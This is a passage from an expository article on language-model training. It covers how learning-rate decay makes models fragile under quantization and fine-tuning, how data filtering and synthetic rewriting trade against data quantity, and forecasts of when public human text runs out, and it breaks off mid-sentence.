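*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the damage from quantization in snapshots from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept its learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for the rest of that period, even as the model reached about 3,300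 tokens per parameter. When the learning rate began to fall, the damage rose sharply to well above any earlier level.

The OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, followed a different schedule but gave a consistent result. Damage increased slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then rose sharply when the rate fell fast.

These are observations of other people's training runs, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At several points, starting at 12 billion tokens, they branched off a separate run and lowered its learning rate to produce a finished model. Quantization damaged the finished models about equally, even though the longest run used about eight times as much text as the shortest.

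They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' study. With the original cosine schedule, damage from quantization again grew with the amount of training data. With a constant learning rate and a late decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one, and the models reached a lower loss before quantization. The schedule therefore explains much of the original finding, but not all of it, because damage still grew in the smaller model.

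The learning rate at the end of training does not fully determine the quantization damage either. In another of their comparisons, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak rate gave a lower loss and less damage than a schedule with a late decay.

### Why smaller steps leave a more fragile model

The suggested link between the learning rate and the damage is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's parameters. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the parameters. Pretraining moves the model downhill into a valley. Noise, quantization and fine-tuning then push it a short distance to one side. This push hardly changes the loss in a wide, flat valley, but raises it a lot in a narrow, steep one.

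Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the damage as approximately

½ × curvature × distance²

where the distance is how far the parameters move and the curvature is measured in the direction of the move. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, and doubling the distance quadruples it. When they compared this with actual fine-tuning runs, it usually overestimated the damage, especially for models with long pretraining. It works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

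A high learning rate keeps a model out of narrow valleys because its steps are too large to settle there. Take a valley with a single parameter x, where the loss is ½hx² and h is the curvature. The slope at x is hx, so a training step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

Each step brings the model closer to the bottom only if the curvature, h, is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In a valley with a curvature of 25, each step would multiply the distance from the bottom by −1.5, so the model would bounce from side to side and climb higher every time. If the learning rate then falls to 0.01, the limit rises to 200, and the model can settle in the same valley. Language models have billions of parameters and more complicated training procedures, and researchers haven't proved that the same limit applies to them.

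In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for the pattern in real models. Calculating sharpness directly takes too much compute for large models, so they estimated it by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose over pretraining in all five models they examined. Two of the five, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, had a constant learning rate followed by a late decay. In both, sharpness was flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell.

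Apertus is a particularly useful case because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives it the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Llama 3 8B. Most of those tokens had no visible effect on its sharpness.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned snapshots from different stages of pretraining, using the same learning rate and number of steps for each. Later snapshots lost more of their general abilities. In SmolLM3, the losses jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. This is the best evidence that catastrophic overtraining and quantization damage have a common cause. However, the study measures how much ability a model loses in fine-tuning, and a later snapshot can lose more than an earlier one but still be better afterward if it was sufficiently better to begin with.

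The researchers also say they haven't proved causation. Developers often change the training text when they lower the learning rate, which could contribute to the jump. But in the 160-million-parameter experiments, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied one setting at a time, and sharpness still rose when the learning rate fell.

### Gentler fine-tuning

The learning rate matters in fine-tuning too, but in the opposite direction. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates, then compared versions that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The versions fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities.

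This happens because large steps are an inefficient way to learn the new task. A step changes the model's internal representations in proportion to its length, but the improvement on the new task grows more slowly. Many small steps can therefore achieve the same improvement with less disruption. Starting from a sharper model had the same effect as using a higher learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that does not harm performance on the new task. They compared models only by how well the models fitted their training examples, so their results don't show how much performance on the new task a developer would lose with a lower rate. Springer and colleagues found that the lowest rates did reduce performance on the new task.

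Making the switch to fine-tuning data less abrupt also helps. Fine-tuning usually moves straight from broad web text to a narrow set of instructions. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared this with shifting gradually from pretraining to instruction data and with mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. Both alternatives reduced the harm from long pretraining and kept strong performance on the new task. A snapshot that looks over-trained under one fine-tuning recipe may therefore be fine under another.

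### Pretraining without the decay

If lowering the learning rate causes the damage, keeping it constant should prevent it. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared a constant learning rate with several decay schedules, fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions, and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each. Some runs included mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning. The table compares the constant rate with the best result from any decay schedule.

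| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
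| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In every row, the model without decay was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, skipping the decay raised the loss before fine-tuning by 0.127. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, that is about three times the reduction in loss that Llama 3 8B got from training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion. A developer who compared the two base models by their loss would have chosen the one that was worse after fine-tuning.

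The improvements after fine-tuning are small (0.3 to 1.4 points) but consistent. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they were larger in the runs with 2 trillion tokens, as one would expect if decay does more harm after longer pretraining. Yano and colleagues also measured sharpness in the 1-billion-parameter models and found it two to three times higher in those trained with decay. Sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, but only a handful of models were compared.

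Watts and colleagues kept the decay and tried to limit sharpness directly, using an existing method called sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the training program moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, works out the update from there, and applies it to the original parameters. This steers the model towards parameter values where nearby values also give a low loss.

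Tests of sharpness-aware training used models with 20 to 150 million parameters and up to 192 billion tokens. For a 60-million-parameter model with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on web text by 0.5 with normal training and by 0.1 with sharpness-aware training, for the same loss on code. The advantage grew with the length of pretraining. It also held when the base models had equal losses, so the method wasn't just slowing training down. Sharpness still rose with more data, though more slowly, which suggests that the method postpones the problem and may not remove it.

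Sharpness-aware training roughly doubles the compute per step. Using it only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate falls, adds about 10% to total training compute and keeps much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2-1B, training the model on another 50 billion tokens after its first 4 trillion. The resulting base model scored slightly lower on average than one with ordinary training, 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 22% to 35% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on two maths data sets and one instruction data set, though there was no improvement with a fourth data set, about music. It also lost 40% less when they quantized it to 4 bits.

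Other remedies take less compute. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay both made models more robust. Of the decay lengths they tried, the last 5% of training was best for fine-tuning, while the last 20% gave the best base model. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the parameters of several snapshots from a run with a constant learning rate. The averaged model was slightly worse than a model with a normal decay at full precision, but at 3 bits it matched or beat every model with a normal decay.

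### What would show harm from data itself

To test whether more pretraining text makes the finished model worse, researchers would have to train several copies of a model on different amounts of text and keep everything else the same, including the peak learning rate, the mixture of text and the length of the learning-rate decay. The text would also have to be fresh, because a base model that overfits on repeated text, as in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gets worse even before fine-tuning. Researchers would then have to fine-tune each copy at the learning rate that works best for it. If the copies trained on more text still ended up worse, the extra text would be the cause.

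Springer and colleagues' small models come close to this, but their longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models have a similar problem. In one set of runs, the learning rate always decayed over the last 10% of training, and ordinary models were still most fragile under quantization after the longest runs. But the longer runs also had longer decays, which the same study found do more damage.

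The remaining evidence that more data itself does harm comes from very small models, such as the 70-million-parameter model that became somewhat more fragile with more text, even with a late decay. In larger models, long stretches at a constant learning rate did little harm. The amount of data may therefore have its own effect when a tiny model is trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, but learning-rate decay looks like the larger cause of fragility in the models people use.

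None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest models in the fine-tuning experiments had 8 billion parameters, and Yano and colleagues did not vary the amount of text at that size. The quantization study included a model with 32 billion parameters, but trained it on fewer than 200 tokens per parameter. None of the fine-tuning studies tested reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in post-training.

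The largest recent open-weight models have far fewer tokens per parameter than the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline. If this ratio is a reasonable guide, the smallest models, such as Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, are most at risk. Even if long pretraining did them some harm, it would not be a mistake, since small over-trained models in Roberts and colleagues' experiments still beat larger ones after fine-tuning, given the same compute.

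Developers can check whether more pretraining made a model worse by fine-tuning earlier snapshots and comparing them with the final one. Outsiders usually can't, because most developers release only the final model.

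## Can better data replace more data?

Models can train on less text if the text is better, but the saving shrinks as training budgets grow. In controlled tests, models trained on carefully selected web pages reached the same benchmark scores with a fifth to two-fifths of the training compute.

### What a poor token is worth

One argument against judging a data set by its token count is that standard filters remove most web text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a sample of Common Crawl through several of these filters. Pages that a classifier recognised as English held 28% of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a fuller set of rules that also removes repetitive pages and pages without ordinary English words, kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, a strict filter that adds de-duplication and a quality ranking, kept 2%.

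A token of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token from an encyclopedia, so if a model learned nothing from the text that RefinedWeb discards, training on the raw crawl would waste 87% of the compute. But some of the discarded text is in languages other than English, and a multilingual model could learn from it.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term to the Chinchilla formula:

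L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse. To measure its effect, the researchers took web text and replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones. They set Q to the share of documents left intact, which ranged from 100% to 50%. At each level of damage, they trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens.

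The fitted β and γ were both about 0.40. With equal exponents, the data term depends only on D × Q, which is the number of tokens in undamaged documents. A damaged document therefore contributed almost nothing, even though half its tokens were still in place. It did no harm beyond using compute. By the fitted formula, damaging half the documents raises the loss by 0.13 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.05 at 10 billion.

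A developer with half-damaged text needs about twice as many tokens to match the loss from clean text. Subramanyam and colleagues describe models as robust to bad data because γ is well below 1, and the loss does rise slowly as quality falls. But β is just as low, so adding tokens also lowers the loss slowly. Damage mattered less in the translation experiments, where the researchers blanked out tokens instead of replacing them, and half-damaged text was worth about 60% as much as clean text.

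Real web pages rarely have such clear-cut flaws. It is hard to say what share of a collection of blog posts is "damaged", so the formula is more useful for understanding the effects of data quality than for planning a training run.

### Beating the power law by pruning

In that formula, better quality has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant. It doesn't change β, so the returns to extra text diminish as quickly as before. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) had made the bolder claim that a developer who chose examples well enough could beat the power law.

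Sorscher and colleagues' theory concerns the perceptron, a simple learning program that sorts points into two groups by drawing a straight boundary between them. With P random examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/P. The decline is slow because many new points lie far from the boundary, where the program already gives the right answer. They proposed ranking the points by their distance from the boundary and training only on the closest ones, which are the hardest to sort.

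When they kept a fixed fraction of the examples, the error fell exponentially at first and then returned to the power law. To keep beating the power law, they had to discard a larger fraction as the collection grew. For instance, a developer might keep half of a collection of 1 million examples but only a tenth of a collection of 100 million. The training set would then grow 20-fold while the raw collection grew 100-fold. This kind of pruning saves training compute but needs an ever larger supply of raw data. It also makes results worse with small collections, where keeping the easy examples works better because the program hasn't yet learned the basics.

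Much as the theory predicts, the error of image classifiers fell faster than a power law on three standard collections of pictures. But the method needs a reliable way to tell hard examples from easy ones. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and most did badly. The best used a lot of compute and needed a label for every image, so the researchers developed a method that did about as well with less compute and no labels.

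A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that ranking methods of this kind generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. This objection is serious because beating the power law depends on heavy pruning.

### Textbooks for small models

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to code in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They built phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs, and pretrained it on 7 billion unique tokens in about eight passes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, phi-1 scored 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6%. By the 6ND rule, StarCoder used more than 200 times as much pretraining compute.

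Most of phi-1's training text was filtered code. The researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files for their educational value to a beginner, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings for the rest of a 35-billion-token collection. They kept about 6 billion tokens and added just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5.

The cleanest test of the filter used a smaller model with 350 million parameters. Its score levelled off at 12.2% when it was trained on unfiltered code, even after 200 billion tokens. It reached 17.7% when trained on filtered code for about 76 billion tokens, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%.

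The comparison with StarCoder is less fair. Phi-1 scored 29% before fine-tuning, and gained the rest of its score from fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. Each exercise asks for a function that matches a short description, as HumanEval's problems do. Gunasekar and colleagues removed exercises that were too similar to the test problems, but practice in the same format still gave phi-1 an advantage. Even without the exercises, though, its 29% was impressive for so little compute.

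*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to common sense and general language. Its model did better than others of its size when trained on filtered web text alone, and about as well as models five times larger when synthetic text was added.

LIMA, another project from 2023 that sometimes comes up in this discussion, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Meta had already pretrained that model on about 1.4 trillion tokens. A thousand good examples may be enough to teach a model how to answer questions, but LIMA is no evidence that they can replace pretraining.

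### How developers build and test a web filter

Most web filters keep pages that resemble a set of good examples, whether those pages are easy or hard. The pruning that Sorscher and colleagues proposed instead selects examples by difficulty.

DataComp-LM, a project for comparing filters, provides a shared pool of web text and fixed training settings, so differences between the resulting models come from the choice of text. Its own filter, DCLM-Baseline, is a simple classifier trained to distinguish two sets of good examples from ordinary web pages: posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms, and a collection of instructions with answers. DataComp-LM chose these sets by trial and error, using benchmark results. The classifier beat several more elaborate methods. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was filtered using ratings of each page's quality from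 a language model.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses benchmarks more openly. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, compares questions from the practice portions of benchmarks with a sample of 10 million web pages. A page ranks highly if it is very similar to any one question. A classifier then learns to recognise the top 10% and picks out similar pages from the whole pool.

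To compare selections at fixed compute, the study trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens, and then on 1.4 trillion. These are the average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Pages selected | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| Similar to 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Similar to the ten benchmarks tested | 62.3 | 66.5 |

A model trained on 140 billion selected tokens came within a point of one trained on ten times as much unselected text. This is strong evidence that the choice of text can matter as much as the amount. But the advantage of selection shrank in the longer runs, from 6.3 points to 3.2 for pages similar to the ten benchmarks and from 4.9 to 1.7 for the others. A shortage of good pages can't explain this, because the top 10% of the 24-trillion-token pool was large enough for the longer runs. The extra text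 may have taught the model trained on unselected pages much of what it would have learned from selected ones.

In the longer runs, DCLM-Baseline scored 64.8, and its whole improvement over unselected text was on exam-style questions. It raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%, made no real difference to the HellaSwag score, and slightly lowered the TriviaQA score.

The study also trained models of many sizes and calculated how much more compute a developer would need without each filter. To match benchmark-targeted ranking, a developer would need 4.7 times as much compute with no selection and 1.8 times as much with DCLM-Baseline. Dividing the two figures implies that matching DCLM-Baseline with no selection would take about 2.6 times as much compute. The comparisons with no selection understate the gain over the raw web, because the pool had already been filtered with the RefinedWeb rules.

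### Better scores or better models?

Selecting training text that resembles a benchmark may raise a model's score on that benchmark more than its general ability. The model that did best in the table, for example, trailed DCLM-Baseline on the 39 other benchmarks, averaging 44.2% against 46.3%. Its 4.7-fold saving therefore came partly from selecting text that resembled the benchmark.

The effect was much larger when the study selected pages for a single benchmark. Training on pages similar to HellaSwag produced a high HellaSwag score but only 28.7% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%. Training on pages similar to MMLU raised the MMLU score to 53.0%.

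Common-sense ideas of quality didn't work well either. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia gave the same average score as no selection, and selecting pages that resembled code from GitHub gave a lower one. The study's two versions of benchmark-targeted ranking and DCLM-Baseline had only 19% of their top pages in common. Whether a page is good therefore depends on the task.

Loss on held-out text is a partial check on this problem, since filtering can't lower that loss merely by training the model on a test's format. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Saada and colleagues, who found that filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

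### Why large budgets favour looser filters

A strict filter leaves less data, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) call this the quality-quantity trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They studied models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs and a filter that kept the best 10%. After 128 million training examples, the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher than the full pool. After about 450 million, the full pool gave higher accuracy. By then, the model had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times and was learning less from the repeats than it would have from new pairs of lower quality.

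Goyal and colleagues concluded that a developer can't choose a filter without knowing the training budget. Image models routinely repeat their data far more often than language models do, so the crossover at 35 repetitions doesn't carry over directly. But the study of benchmark-targeted ranking found the same pattern in language models that never repeated any text. The best share of the pool to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³, and roughly followed

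share kept (%) = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the training compute. Larger models can apparently learn from pages that only waste a smaller model's time.

The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the budget of Llama 3.1 405B. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the study's runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, applies to a pool that its developers had already cleaned, and assumes compute-optimal training. When model size was held fixed and training was extended, the best filter loosened much more slowly. A fairly strict filter should therefore still suit a small, heavily over-trained model, but such a model also needs the most text for its size. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens left after filtering, so Llama 3 8B would have needed about four passes through it to reach its 15 trillion training tokens.

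Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers should eventually stop filtering. They compared a raw sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions, and trained each model for as many passes as needed. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with the raw text than with most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions.

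Mohri and colleagues also added documents with the words in random order. Once the 330-million-parameter model had trained for long enough, most of these additions improved it, presumably because related words still appear together in a shuffled document. This is compatible with Subramanyam and colleagues' finding that damaged documents were almost worthless, because the experiments differed. Subramanyam and colleagues replaced good documents with damaged ones and allowed a single pass, whereas Mohri and colleagues added the shuffled documents to the original text and put no limit on compute. A poor document can be worth including when compute is abundant, even if training on it would be wasteful when compute is scarce.

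Mohri and colleagues looked for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and found more than ten times as many pages supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. This ratio matters because a model could learn false statements, which might make them more dangerous than nonsense.

Compute will remain scarce for a long time by this standard. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become better than training on its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. The projection rests on samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be far off, but it would have to be very wrong for raw web text to be the best choice today. Developers with large budgets may soon have little reason to pick only the best tenth of a cleaned collection, but they will probably still want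 to remove spam.

### Rewritten and synthetic text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a poor web page instead of discarding it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in the clear style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. They also had it write textbook chapters from scratch.

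Mixing about 30% rewritten pages with 70% ordinary ones gave the best results. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rewritten text was no faster, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. The mixtures probably work because rewriting makes a page easier to learn from, while the ordinary pages supply variety. Larger models also seemed to benefit less from a high share of synthetic text.

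The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so a good filter may have provided part of the speed-up anyway. Nemotron-CC, in which 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rewritten text, allows a rough comparison with a cleaner baseline. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that in 1.4-trillion-token runs, Nemotron-CC scored 64.9 without further selection, compared with 63.3 for the pool in the table. Nemotron-CC was also de-duplicated more thoroughly, which could account for some of the 1.6-point difference.

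Rewriting text also takes compute. A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 14 billion operations to read a token and another 14 billion to write one. If a rewritten page is as long as the original, each rewritten token takes 28 billion operations, nearly five times the 6 billion needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on it. If a third of the training text is rewritten, the total compute per training token rises from 6 billion operations to about 15 billion, which reduces a five- to tenfold speed-up to a two- to fourfold one. When training a 70-billion-parameter model, the rewriting would add only about 2% to the compute. Developers can also reuse the text to train several models, which lowers the rewriting compute per model.

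Using a larger model to rewrite training text seems to help only up to a point. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better for training than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. They also saw no sign of the deterioration some researchers had feared from training on rewritten text, though they tested only one round of training models on other models' text.

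Developers now use very different amounts of synthetic text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B without any synthetic text from other models. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4. Arcee, an American developer, had over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens, including at least 2.1 trillion tokens of newly rewritten web text. The French company Pleias trained a 321-million-parameter model entirely on synthetic text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

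### Facts still need coverage

Rewriting a page can make it clearer, but it can't reliably add facts the page doesn't contain, so a model that will be asked about many facts still needs training text that covers them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), general ability did very little to make up for a subject missing from the training data. Models trained on text with the medical content deliberately removed scored close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The largest of these models had a loss on medical text as high as that of a model trained on unfiltered text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

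A quality filter that favours clear explanations of common topics could easily discard the only page about a rare disease or a small town by accident. That may be why DCLM-Baseline helped so much with exam questions and not at all with trivia. Benchmark-targeted ranking also helped unevenly. Applying it to Nemotron-CC had the same effect as increasing compute about tenfold on ARC-Easy, a school science test, but only 2.8-fold on WebQuestions, which asks for facts about people and places.

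### How large the saving is

Training a model on fewer tokens takes proportionally less compute. Suppose each token of a better data set is worth q ordinary tokens. The model then learns as if it had trained on qD tokens, while training still takes 6ND operations. In the Chinchilla formula, this is the same as having q times the compute. A developer can train the same model to the same loss with 1/q of the tokens, or use the same amount of compute to train a better model.

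For web text that has already had basic cleaning, q is estimated at about 2.6 for a good general filter and 4.7 for one tuned to the tests. For rewritten text, the measured multiples are five to ten relative to unfiltered pages, not counting the compute used to write it. The gains from filtering and rewriting can't simply be multiplied together, because the two methods partly fix the same faults. Most of the estimates come from training runs of 10²² FLOP or less, and the advantage shrinks in longer runs, which suggests that q is lower for frontier models.

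If Llama 3 8B's training text were 2.6 times as effective, the model would need about 5.8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion to reach the same loss. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of the better text would lower the loss by only about 0.01. For a small model already trained far past the compute-optimal point, better text of the same general kind therefore mainly reduces the training needed, although scores on particular tests may rise more than one would expect from the small drop in loss.

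Better data therefore reduces the text needed to reach a given level of performance, but developers have not responded by using less. Alibaba doubled its training text from 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Zhipu AI went from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Strict filtering also means developers have to collect more raw text. For example, DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens came from a crawl of 240 trillion.

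## What happens when new text runs out?

If training data sets keep growing as they did up to 2024, then between 2026 and 2032 a single training run will use all the good public text that people have written. Developers can then train on the same text again, which works almost as well as new text for about four passes, but repeating it too often makes the model worse. Newer methods let models learn more from each token but need far more compute, which favours the developers who already have the most.

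### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. They started from Google's search index, which they put at 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the index holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

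They then judged that only 10% to 40% of web text, after de-duplication, is good enough to train on, and multiplied the remainder by three to five because developers can repeat it. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the result at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion includes repeats, so it represents only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. A filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline's would leave much less.

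Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand to forecast when a training run would use the whole stock of text. One extends the past growth in data set size, about 2.4-fold per year. The other estimates how much compute developers will be able to afford and assumes they will train on 20 tokens per parameter. The median forecast was 2028, with a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

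### Has the forecast held up?

The forecast was accurate for a year. At 2.4-fold growth a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the largest data set would have reached 36 trillion in April 2025, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3. By April 2026 it would have reached about 86 trillion. But the largest data sets that developers have disclosed in 2026 are no bigger than Qwen3's. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion for its larger model, and Microsoft used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, finisky's blog post about the model's technical report.

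One possible exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI lists at 150 trillion tokens. But Epoch AI lists only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger number is weak evidence of a data set that size because it is so far from every other entry.

The largest 2026 data sets, at 33 trillion tokens, are about 11% of the estimated stock. If growth resumed at 2.4-fold per year from mid-2026, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, so the forecast is still plausible. If disclosed data sets stay near their current size, the stock will last much longer. The undisclosed data sets of the leading closed developers may still be growing.

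Token counts also don't show how much human text a developer has used. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, of which 6.5 trillion were web pages rewritten by other models. Other developers repeat text. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main training stage of 10 trillion tokens, followed by another trillion taken only from the best part of the same collection.

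Most developers reveal too little for anyone to separate new, repeated and synthetic text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 openly released models and groups of models against a fixed list of disclosure requirements. The documentation adequately reported the size of the training data for 37 of them, but reported its subject areas for only three and its languages for only two.

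### Why over-training uses up text sooner

The forecast assumes compute-optimal training. Over-training, in the technical sense, uses more text for the same amount of compute. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/M, and putting this into C = 6ND gives

D = √(M × C / 6)

The amount of text therefore grows with the square root of M. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the compute-optimal ratio reasonable for frontier models. At that ratio, a run takes about 2.2 times as much text. Data sets grow by that factor in a little under a year, so the stock runs out about a year earlier. The run that uses it up would also use less compute, about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

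Mixture-of-experts models have the same effect because they activate few parameters and can process more tokens with the same compute. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with that budget and 20 tokens per parameter would have needed only 5.7 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used.

### What a repeated token is worth

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how often the text repeated. Training for four epochs, or four passes over the same text, was nearly as good as training on new text. The largest model's loss after four epochs on 44 billion tokens was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

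They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, called effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. They estimated from their experiments that R* is about 15, so each epoch is worth about 6% less than the one before. To predict the loss, they replace D with D′ in the Chinchilla formula and make a similar adjustment for models that are too large for their data.

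For a collection of one trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last epoch, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 85% |
| 8 | 8 trillion | 6.6 trillion | 65% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 8% |
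| Unlimited | – | 16 trillion | 0% |

Llama 3 8B would have needed about four passes through DCLM-Baseline to reach its 15 trillion training tokens. By this formula, those passes would have been worth about 14 trillion fresh tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the difference would raise the loss by less than 0.001, so moderate repetition is a small drawback if it allows training on better text.

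Muennighoff and colleagues also tried adding Python code to English text. In the best case, this helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

### When repetition starts to do harm

In the effective-data formula, extra epochs eventually become useless but never harmful. This is a simplification, since some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models got worse partway through training, including ones trained for 44 epochs. The researchers left this effect out of the formula because they expected that suitable settings could prevent it.

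Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm back in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula is

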